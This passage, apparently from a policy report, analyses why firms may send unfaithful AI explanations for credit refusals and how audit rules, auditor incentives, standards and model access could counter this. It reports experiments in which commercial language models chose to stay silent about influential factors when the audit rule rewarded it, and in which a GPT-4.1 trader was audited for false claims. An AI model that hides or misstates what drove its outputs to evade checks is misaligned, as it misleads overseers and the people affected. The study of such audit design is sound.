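They illustrate this with K = 1 and F = 4, which reduces the condition to d³ > d′. If audits initially catch half of all misconduct, the firm invests in explainability as long as a unit of it raises detection by less than 12.5 percentage points. If audits catch only 20%, the limit is 0.8 points, so almost any help to the auditor leads the firm to obscure its model. The units are arbitrary, but because d is cubed, poor audits are much more likely to backfire than good ones.

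If the regulator cannot detect anything at the outset, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance, and the regulator does not audit. Lambin and Raizonville suggest this is why most machine-learning models are black boxes. Accuracy is at least as likely a reason, since firms would often choose complex models for their better predictions even without a regulator.

Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their models are can encourage or discourage investment in explainability. An explainable model signals that the firm probably complies, so the regulator can audit it less, which rewards the investment. But the regulator may also target explainable models because audits of them are more likely to succeed. This behavior, which Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism, can discourage investment when fines are small and explainability helps the auditor much more than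 the firm.

In *From Black Box to Glass Box*, the published version of the work, Lambin and Raizonville (2025) again conclude that audits may increase the number of black-box models. The result is theoretical and concerns the clarity of a whole model, not the truth of individual letters. For letters, the effect probably depends on access to the model. An auditor who can query the model freely can test it directly and learns little more from faithful letters, so the lender has little reason to fear sending them. A consumer group that has only past decisions relies on the letters, so a lender with something to hide has a strong reason to make them vague or false.

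Lambin and Raizonville also assume that the regulator has to prove misconduct. They expect that firms would have a much stronger incentive to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence instead, because an obscure AI model would make that harder.

### Paying for the right kind of explanation

A regulator may also care more about which parts of the model an explanation covers than about how faithful it is overall. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator who cannot take in a lender's whole model and sees only a linear approximation of it based on a few features. The regulator sets the weights in this approximation, and the lender may use any model that matches them.

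An "agnostic" explainer chooses the features that best reproduce the lender's preferred model f, by minimizing the average of

(f(x) − formula)².

A "targeted" explainer chooses the features that best reproduce the disagreement between the two sides. If f* is the model the regulator would prefer, it minimizes the average of

(f(x) − f*(x) − formula)².

Suppose half of all job applicants have a degree, 30% have a gap in their résumé, and both facts affect a screening score equally. If the formula can include only one feature, the agnostic explainer selects the degree, because applicants differ more in whether they have one. But if résumé gaps are more common among women, a regulator worried about sex discrimination needs to know about the gap.

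Blattner and colleagues prove that the targeted explainer is better when the regulator and the lender disagree about how the model should score people. General-purpose tools that try to lose as little information as possible are therefore usually inefficient for regulation, even if they describe the model well on average. Blattner and colleagues also find that banning complex models is better than requiring explanations only if the disagreement is harder to summarize in a simple formula than the regulator's preferred model is.

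They tested this on the credit records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables, and the explanations used five. In the simulation, the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%, and the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority applicants and others.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average score | Prediction error |
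|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.101 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 0.062 | 0.110 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.87 | 0.046 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.103 |

The targeted explainer almost eliminated the gap in approval rates, while prediction error rose by about 10%, compared with 18% for the simple model. However, the gap in average scores was only slightly smaller than with the agnostic explainer, so much of the advantage may depend on the 85% cutoff. In a second test, where the regulator cared about prediction errors in a recession, the error was 0.178 without a constraint, 0.156 with the agnostic explainer and 0.155 with the targeted one. The data therefore strongly support regulating complex models through explanations, but provide weaker support for targeting.

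Such a formula takes little computation, since fitting it to 60,000 credit files requires 60,000 runs of the model, about as many as six of the Shapley attributions in the 512-token example. A regulator could get much of what it needs without making the lender pay for a faithful explanation of every refusal. But the formula would not tell any one borrower why the lender refused them. Another limitation is that the lender in this study wants only accurate predictions. A lender that wanted to discriminate could try to do so through the hundreds of variables the formula leaves out.

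### When buyers cannot see quality

Many lenders buy explanation tools from vendors and may not know how faithful the explanations are. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that good products can disappear from a market when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. His example was the market for used cars, some of which are "lemons."

Faithful explanation tools could disappear from the market if lenders cannot tell them from tools that only produce plausible letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenders would pay $120,000 a year for a tool they knew to be faithful and $40,000 for one that only produces plausible letters. The faithful tool costs its vendor $100,000 a year to supply, and the other costs almost nothing. If half of the tools on sale are faithful and lenders cannot tell which, they will pay $80,000 for an average tool. Vendors of faithful tools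 cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market and the price falls to $40,000. A lender and a vendor of a faithful tool would both have gained from a sale at $110,000, but the vendor had no way to convince the lender that the tool was faithful.

In this example, the market for faithful tools survives if at least three-quarters of the tools on sale are faithful, because the tools are then worth at least $100,000 on average. But any vendor could secretly substitute the cheap version and keep the savings, so the market might still collapse.

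A person who receives a refusal letter may never learn that the reason it gives is false, whereas the buyer of a bad used car finds out when it breaks down. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Reputation is a weak safeguard for such products because customers may not know that they have anything to complain about.

An experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) shows how this can happen. In it, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with help from an AI. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, which the researchers attribute to the explanations being equally persuasive in both cases. Since the AI was right 73% of the time, the explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall. A hospital that looked only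 at average results would see this improvement and miss that the explanations made the AI's mistakes harder to catch. The experiment is indirect evidence about explanation tools because it compared right and wrong diagnoses, not faithful and unfaithful explanations.

Markets can work much better when customers see what they are getting. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms whose customers can see how much each firm explains and are willing to pay for it. In the model, explanation tools cost nothing. An unregulated market can then do as well as a regulated one, because firms can charge more for products that come with explanations. Requiring full explanations can leave both firms and consumers worse off, partly because firms lose a way to differ from each other and avoid a price war.

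The model leaves out both compute costs and false explanations, and the second omission matters more. Even if explanations cost something, customers who could judge them could pay for the ones worth having. But if customers cannot judge them, a firm can charge for a full explanation and supply a false one. Refused loan applicants are even worse off, because they are not paying customers and have little power to reward a lender for telling the truth.

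Lenders can check an explanation tool before buying it more easily than a buyer can check a used car, because they can query their own models and run a spot check for a few dollars. They therefore miss a weak tool's faults largely because few of them test systematically, as earlier surveys of practitioners suggested.

### Profiting from the choice of explanation

Some firms would choose a misleading explanation even if computation were free. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists motives that have little to do with compute. One is to avoid liability by hiding discrimination, as the lender could in the earlier example of the woman refused a loan. The maker of a self-driving car could likewise choose an explanation that blames a crash on outside factors instead of a design flaw.

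A firm can also choose explanations that fit its prejudices. Even if a lender's model treats two groups of applicants identically, the lender might tell the group it prefers to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tell the other that they would need a far higher income or a different age. Other firms could choose explanations for profit. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a healthcare provider that favors explanations pointing to more expensive treatments.

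Choosing the most convenient explanation can take more computation than sending the first one. Goethals and colleagues show what ten methods returned for one refused applicant in a public Australian credit dataset. Nine found a change that would have led to approval, and the changes varied so widely that switching methods could bring any feature into the explanation. A lender could run all ten methods, instead of one, to find the least awkward reason.

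Greene and colleagues explore a business model in which firms sell advertisements next to their explanations. A job applicant who learns that Python skills would have led to an interview might see an advertisement for a Python course. Using typical search advertising rates, they estimate that 2.56% of refused credit card applicants would click, earning the firm $3.44 per click, or about 9 cents per refused applicant. That would almost pay for the hypothetical 10-cent explanation. But the advertisement would also earn money next to a cheap explanation, so it gives the firm no reason to buy the faithful one.

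It might even give the firm a reason not to. If s is what the firm gains per letter by choosing a convenient explanation, the faithful tool costs less only if

N(c₁ − c₀ + s) < adF + B.

Suppose the firm could raise its advertising income from 9 to 12 cents a letter by always choosing the reason that advertisers value most. With a million letters, it would give up $30,000 by reporting faithfully. The left side would rise from $99,900 to $129,900, and the firm would prefer the misleading explanations even if the chance of detection were 50%. The chance would likely be lower, because it is hard to catch a firm that selects among true explanations.

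### What a firm gains from faithful explanations

Firms also have their own reasons to want the truth about their models. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how researchers in the mid-1990s trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. The network rated patients with asthma as low-risk and would not have admitted them. Most of the asthma patients in the training data had survived, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. An explanation that seemed plausible but left out asthma could have hidden this error, and patients could have died.

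A lender with a similar fault in its model could lose far more than $99,900 in bad loans. But it would not need a million faithful explanations to find the fault. A thousand might be enough, and at 10 cents each they would cost $100. The lender could use the faithful tool for debugging and still send applicants letters with cheap explanations. Debugging mainly reduces the setup cost of faithful letters, because a lender that has already installed the tool for its engineers pays only for the extra computation.

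Trust is another possible benefit. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) describe explanations as a way to build trust and encourage people to adopt AI. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they warned that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions and make people less willing to use AI. A vendor whose tool caused a public scandal could lose many customers at once. That loss depends on someone exposing the tool, so for refusal letters it works more like a larger fine than a separate benefit.

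Liability can encourage or discourage faithful explanations, because a false reason may make a lender look worse in a lawsuit, while a true one may prompt someone to sue. Greene and colleagues warn that people who receive explanations may contest the decision or accuse the firm of discrimination, and that these risks could outweigh the benefits for some firms. The private benefit B can therefore be negative.

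Employees may prefer not to know whether an AI discriminates. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of who would repay. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants became more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay did not. This difference almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information.

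People can also undervalue explanations for less selfish reasons. In another experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused a borrower's high-risk label. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a label based on the gap would now be a mistake. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only among participants whom the researchers had guided through the reasoning. A company's managers would have more time and expertise than these participants, but they could still underestimate B in the same way.

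Falling compute prices are the most predictable force in favor of faithful explanations. If the price of computation halved in the invented example, a million faithful explanations would cost $49,950 more than cheap ones. That is just below the $50,000 expected fine with a 20% chance of detection, so the firm would switch to faithful ones without any change in the law. But if it also moved to a model that needed twice as much computation per run, the difference would return to $99,900.

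### The premise that matters most

The five-step argument depends most on premise 2, that auditors cannot cheaply tell faithful explanations from plausible ones. Premise 4, that money for audits is short, can seem equally important because the choice condition multiplies the probability of an audit by the probability of detection, so doubling either one has the same effect.

However, the detection probability also affects how often a regulator wants to audit. In Lambin and Raizonville's example, with K = 1, F = 4, a compliance cost of q² and explainability held fixed, the audit and compliance probabilities are both 33% if audits catch half of all misconduct. If audits catch only 20%, the audit probability falls to 19% and the compliance probability to 7%. Audits that find little are a poor use of public money, so a regulator that cannot tell good explanations from bad ones will tend to check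 fewer of them.

A bigger budget would not help an auditor whose test cannot distinguish the two tools. With a cheap, reliable test, an auditor could work effectively even on a small budget. Lenders could also use the test to compare vendors' tools before buying, which would remove much of the lemons problem. Premise 3, about vague laws, also depends partly on detection, because an auditor's finding leads to a fine only if a court accepts the test behind it.

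The cost gap in premise 1 can still determine which kind of explanation an honest firm chooses if the firm must provide many explanations, uses a large model and faces weak audits. In the invented example, the gap no longer affects the choice once the probability of detection exceeds 40%. An auditor who can query the model freely could plausibly exceed that for claims about single factors, while one who sees only past decisions often could not. But access to the model does not guarantee good detection, and New York City's review of published hiring audits showed that lack of access is not always the reason detection fails.

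## Audit rules and standards that reward faithful explanations

An auditor with full access to a model can still check the wrong claims, or have a reason to keep quiet about what the checks find. Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies can address both problems. Each remedy works by changing some part of the condition under which faithful explanations cost a firm less than cheap ones:

N(c₁ − c₀ + s) < adF + B.

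As before, N is the number of letters, c₁ − c₀ is the difference in cost per letter, s is the gain per letter from picking convenient explanations, adF is the expected fine (audit chance × detection probability × fine), and B is the firm's private benefit.

### Choosing which claims to check

The 59-decision spot check tested every factor in each sampled letter, which is practical with five factors. With 500 factors and 96 replacements for each, checking one letter would take 48,000 model calls. The auditor would then have to choose which factors to check, and the choice affects d.

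It seems sensible to check the factors that the provider calls important. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards the provider for leaving real causes out. In their model, the auditor first announces how it will score reports and which factors it will check. The provider then rates each factor's influence from 0 to 1. Its expected penalty is

Σ σⱼ × [(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n],

where pⱼ is the rating of factor j, Δⱼ is its true influence, σⱼ is the chance that the auditor checks it, and n is the number of replacements per check. The last term is noise. Even an accurate rating incurs some penalty, because an estimate from a few replacements rarely equals the true influence.

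If σⱼ is fixed, the provider cannot avoid the noise and does best by telling the truth. But if the auditor checks highly rated factors more often, a rating of zero avoids both the check and the noise. Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a share α of the checks:

σⱼ = αk/m + (1 − α)k × pⱼ/Σp,

where k is the number of checks and m is the number of factors. The auditor spreads the reserved checks evenly over all factors, whatever the report says, and the rest follow the ratings. The total number of checks stays the same.

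Suppose a lender's model relies on income, with an influence of 0.8, and on the applicant's neighborhood, with an influence of 0.5. The auditor checks one factor per letter, using three replacements. The lender's expected penalties are:

| Lender's report | All checks follow the ratings | 10% of checks reserved | All checks reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Neighborhood rated zero | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.193 |
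| Both rated zero | 0 | 0.051 | 0.513 |

Hiding the neighborhood is advantageous when all checks follow the ratings, but not when 10% of them are held in reserve. Rating both factors at zero remains advantageous even with that reserve. But a lender usually has to give some reason for a refusal, and an auditor could fail any report that gives none.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how a perfectly rational provider would respond in 4,000 cases. When the checks followed the ratings, the provider rated 36.9% of all factors zero even though they had some influence. These were probably all the factors that mattered. Judging by the paper's other figures, the remaining 63.1% seem to have had no influence, so their zeros were correct. With a 10% reserve, about 98% of the ratings were truthful. Two other scoring rules gave the same pattern.

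Paying the provider a bonus for each important factor it reports causes the opposite problem, exaggeration. Rating an irrelevant factor at 0.39 carries an expected penalty of only 0.39² = 0.15 if the auditor checks it, so the provider gains from the false rating whenever the bonus is larger. With a bonus, the rational provider exaggerated 63.1% of the factors.

A 10% reserve will not always be enough. If every factor has the same influence Δ, the paper's condition for truth to beat complete silence simplifies to

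α > (1 − Δ)/(1 − Δ + nΔ).

With three replacements, the reserve must exceed 25% when Δ is 0.5 and 57% when Δ is 0.2. With 96 replacements, 4% is enough even when Δ is 0.2. The 10% reserve probably worked so well in the simulation because most factors either always changed the answer or never did. Such factors produce no noise, so the provider gains nothing by hiding them.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues offered five commercial models a menu of reports. When the menu stated the expected reward for each report, the models almost always picked the one with the highest reward, which was silence under one audit rule and the truth under the other. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Changing the audit rule may therefore do little to improve a current model's self-explanations.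 Firms may respond more strongly, because a lender's compliance staff could work out a table like the one above, but the experiments did not include firms.

When there are many factors, a small reserve also gives each one little chance of being checked. With 500 factors and 50 checks per letter, a 10% reserve provides five random checks, so a hidden factor has a 1% chance of being checked in each letter. If the lender hides the same factor every time, the auditor has a 45% chance of checking it at least once in 59 letters and a 95% chance in 300. At three replacements per check and the earlier token price, 300 letters cost about $23 in compute. The auditor could also use more of the reserve on the factors a lender has the strongest reasons to hide, such as sex or neighborhood.

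*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* tested whether an auditor could check fewer claims per report. One copy of the language model GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed deals, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader attached four claims to each deal, for example that its risk was within the limit. Audits took place 30% of the time. When audits covered one random claim, 0.6% of approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when they covered all four.

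The paper attributes this to deterrence, but bad approvals were below 1% even without audits. Under the paper's deterrence condition, the trader should have expected to gain from lying in the basic setup. A successful lie gained the trader V = 1, getting caught lost it L = 2, and the chance p of getting caught was at most 30%, so p(V + L) was at most 0.9, less than the gain of 1. The trader apparently did not respond to this incentive. The single-claim audits also never found a fault, while 26% of the full audits did.

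In the same experiment, the risk manager approved over 96% of borderline but acceptable deals when the trader attached claims, and at most about 9% when it did not. A regulator that treats missing claims as failures could similarly give honest firms a reason to make checkable statements, which would raise B. Dishonest firms would make such statements too, so the regulator would still have to check some of them.

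### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good audit rule raises the probability of detection only if auditors report what they find. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor every year.

The state already had safeguards that the Illinois Act lacks. It certified auditors, rechecked them every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably took few measurements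 or none.

The researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

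Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories in the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions the most.

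This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can matter more than formal qualifications. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the auditor's work, because a factory can still pay for a favorable report. The regulator was also willing to punish factories, and about 10% of them had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the trial. In New York City, where the expected fine was close to zero, more honest audits would have given employers less reason to change.

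The conflict of interest is much the same when an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor. Repeating a measurement could be easier than in Gujarat, because pollution varies from day to day, while a stored model with fixed random settings gives the same answer to the same application. Repeating a fifth of the lender's spot check would cost about $3 in compute. However, the Gujarat engineers could rely on legal limits and standard sampling methods. A second AI auditor can repeat a test of one factor, but cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful if the two auditors use different tests.

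Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms audited the factories. Far fewer organizations can audit a frontier developer, so a random draw might assign an auditor without the necessary skills, or often pick the same one. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Such a body could organize repeat checks. Accreditation alone would probably not be enough, given that Gujarat's auditors already had it.

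### What technical standards require

Repeat checks would be easier to defend in court if a technical standard specified the test. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* in September 2025. It has a section on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. But according to BSI's summary of its scope, the document "describes approaches and methods" and "provides guidance" on when they apply. That scope does not include a minimum score for faithfulness. A 2025 ISO/IEC draft had an annex on concerns and limitations, with a part on "excessive persuasion", which is close to the problem of plausible but unfaithful explanations. The annex was informative, so it imposed no requirements.

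In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made "explanation accuracy" one of its four principles of explainable AI. Such a principle sets a goal for lenders but doesn't specify how an examiner would measure explanation accuracy.

European standards could have more legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, firms that follow certain standards for the AI Act will receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities will presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission has requested standards on subjects including transparency and human oversight, and it lists the accuracy of AI systems separately from transparency.

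The draft transparency standard contains both requirements and guidance and applies to every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard this general is unlikely to specify which comparison applicant or list of factors a credit lender should use. If it requires documentation but no faithfulness test, a developer could comply even if its tool is unfaithful, and the presumption would make it harder for a regulator to object. The expected fine adF in the choice condition would then fall, whereas a standard with a good test would raise it.

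The standards are also late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the European standards bodies' target for having them ready as the last quarter of 2026. But the draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment only in May, and the draft on human oversight was open for comment until October 7, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Final versions of all the standards therefore look unlikely by the end of the year. The delay at least leaves time to add a faithfulness test before high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027.

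### Fixing the method and the passing score

A standard could require each provider to commit to an explanation method before seeing the results, which would reduce s. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers declare their random seeds in advance and disclose all settings and the computing budget, measured in model evaluations rather than seconds because a faster computer can search through more explanations in the same time. The standard also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, or the provider can choose the most convenient of several equally good explanations.

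These requirements cost little to follow, but a poor choice of method could stay in force for years. They also let a provider try many methods on old applications before choosing one. An industry-wide method would remove that freedom, as long as the industry did not choose the method for its own convenience.

A regulator might prefer to let firms use any method that reaches a minimum score, but a single minimum for every task would be hard to set. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same five models averaged 0.97 on arithmetic, 0.71 on questions about social bias and 0.46 on common-sense questions. If the minimum were 0.75, a lender could always pass by rating every factor 0.5. Merging factors into broader groups can also raise the score.

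It would be better to fix the list of factors and measure how much an explanation improves on an uninformative one:

improvement = 1 − (error of the explanation / error of rating everything 0.5).

In the earlier hiring example, the model's average squared error was 0.20, and rating everything 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25. The improvement is 20% (1 − 0.20/0.25), which sounds much less impressive than the original score of 0.80.

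Firms can also game a fixed metric by hiding a sensitive factor, which Hinns and colleagues point out can improve an explanation's score. If a search for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal is not allowed to change the applicant's sex, it has fewer options to try and may find a better-scoring answer with the same compute. A rule that rewarded high scores could therefore reward hiding the factor. A provider that knew which replacements an auditor would use could also train its explanation tool to do well only on those. An auditor can make this harder by drawing the replacements at random after the provider has sent its letters. But the measured influence of a single factor can change with the replacements, so random draws also raise the chance of failing an honest firm.

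Because some firms might need protection from very high costs, a regulator could set a ceiling of, say, 10 cents per explanation, which would limit the cost gap for a million letters to $100,000. The regulator could test methods itself and require the most faithful one that costs less than the ceiling. Spending up to the ceiling should not be enough to comply, since a firm could waste the money on extra Shapley samples that add no faithfulness. As computing became cheaper, the regulator could require better methods without a new law. It would have to keep its list of methods up to date, and lenders would have to replace outdated tools.

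### Requiring models that people can understand

A more radical remedy is to use models that don't need post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions when understandable ones are available. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be as complex as the black box, so any simpler explanation has to be wrong in some cases. A lender can read the reasons directly from an understandable model, which makes c₁ − c₀ almost zero. Rudin also argued that understandable models are often about as accurate as black boxes for well-organized data such as credit records.

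Whether that holds for lending depends on how simple the model has to be. In the credit study by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, the five-variable model lost more accuracy than a complex model regulated through a five-variable explanation. But five variables is a severe limit. A scorecard with 30 variables, or a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable, might lose much less accuracy.

Even a small loss of accuracy can cost more than computing explanations. Simple targeting rules cost a firm an estimated 23 cents per person, more than twice the hypothetical 10 cents for a faithful explanation, though that estimate comes from marketing rather than lending. A lender with a small model could probably afford to keep it and pay for the explanations. A lender that uses a large language model to make credit decisions might spend less by switching to a simpler model.

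Understandable models also make false explanations easier to catch, which raises d. Hinns and colleagues give an example of a model whose decisions depend on gender and whether income exceeds 50,000, with income having opposite effects for men and women. Suppose a lender with this model claimed to use a linear one. In its letters, it would tell some refused women that they needed a higher income and some refused men that they needed a lower one. No linear model using just those two facts could produce both kinds of letter, so a consumer group could expose the false claim without access to the model.

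Even a simple model leaves some choices open. In the earlier scorecard example, the main reason for refusal changed from income to length of residence depending on which average the lender used for comparison, so a regulator would still have to specify which average to use.

### Access, public money and taxes

Giving the regulator the right to query a lender's model may be the least expensive way to raise the detection probability in lending. The lender would have to keep a copy of each version it used and answer the regulator's test applications. The regulator would also need assurance that the copy was the model the lender had used, which cryptographic proofs can provide for small models.

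Access to a frontier developer involves more security risks and staff time. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They find that even in the best current outside assessments, auditors do not draw extensively on non-public information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, likewise concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. More access will help only if enough people know how to use it.

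Governments could also pay for auditors' computing, which would allow more audits and so raise a. This would make little difference for lenders, because the computing for each spot check costs only about $15. In the invented example with a million letters, the $99,900 cost gap would cover the computing for 6,660 spot checks, so a government that wanted faithful explanations would get more from funding checks than from subsidizing letters.

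Public funding matters more for investigations of frontier developers. Ten investigations a year on the scale of METR's work at OpenAI would use about $4 million of computation. If a public fund paid for it, investigators would not depend on credits from the company they were investigating. They would still need the company's permission to run its private models, and funding would not have let METR query the model OpenAI had deactivated.

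*Strategyproof Explainable AI* (Norman, 2022) proposes taxing firms for the harm that each feature of their algorithms causes. Suppose two firms each use one harmful feature in their pricing algorithms. Either feature alone costs consumers $60, and the two together cost $80. The Shapley value splits the $80 equally, so each firm owes $40. If one firm drops its feature, the other owes the full $60.

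Suppose the feature is worth $70 to firm A and $30 to firm B. Firm B drops its feature because the tax exceeds its value, and firm A keeps its own and pays $60. Neither gains by misstating what its feature is worth, since firm B would pay $40 for something worth $30 and firm A would risk losing a $10 profit. Norman uses an earlier theorem by Moulin and Shenker to show that even groups of firms cannot gain by misstating their values together. The result is not perfectly efficient, because keeping both features would have produced a total gain of $20 instead of $10. But Moulin and Shenker also show that Shapley shares have the smallest worst-case loss among a broad class of such taxes.

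The proposal is of limited help against false explanations because it assumes that a firm that hides a feature from the regulator also loses the benefit of using it. In practice, a lender could avoid the tax by continuing to use an applicant's neighborhood while manipulating the explanation so that the feature seemed not to matter. The tax therefore depends on the same detection probability as a fine. The model also assumes that the regulator already knows how much harm every combination of features causes. Taxing a feature such as sex would also put a price on discrimination that the law forbids.
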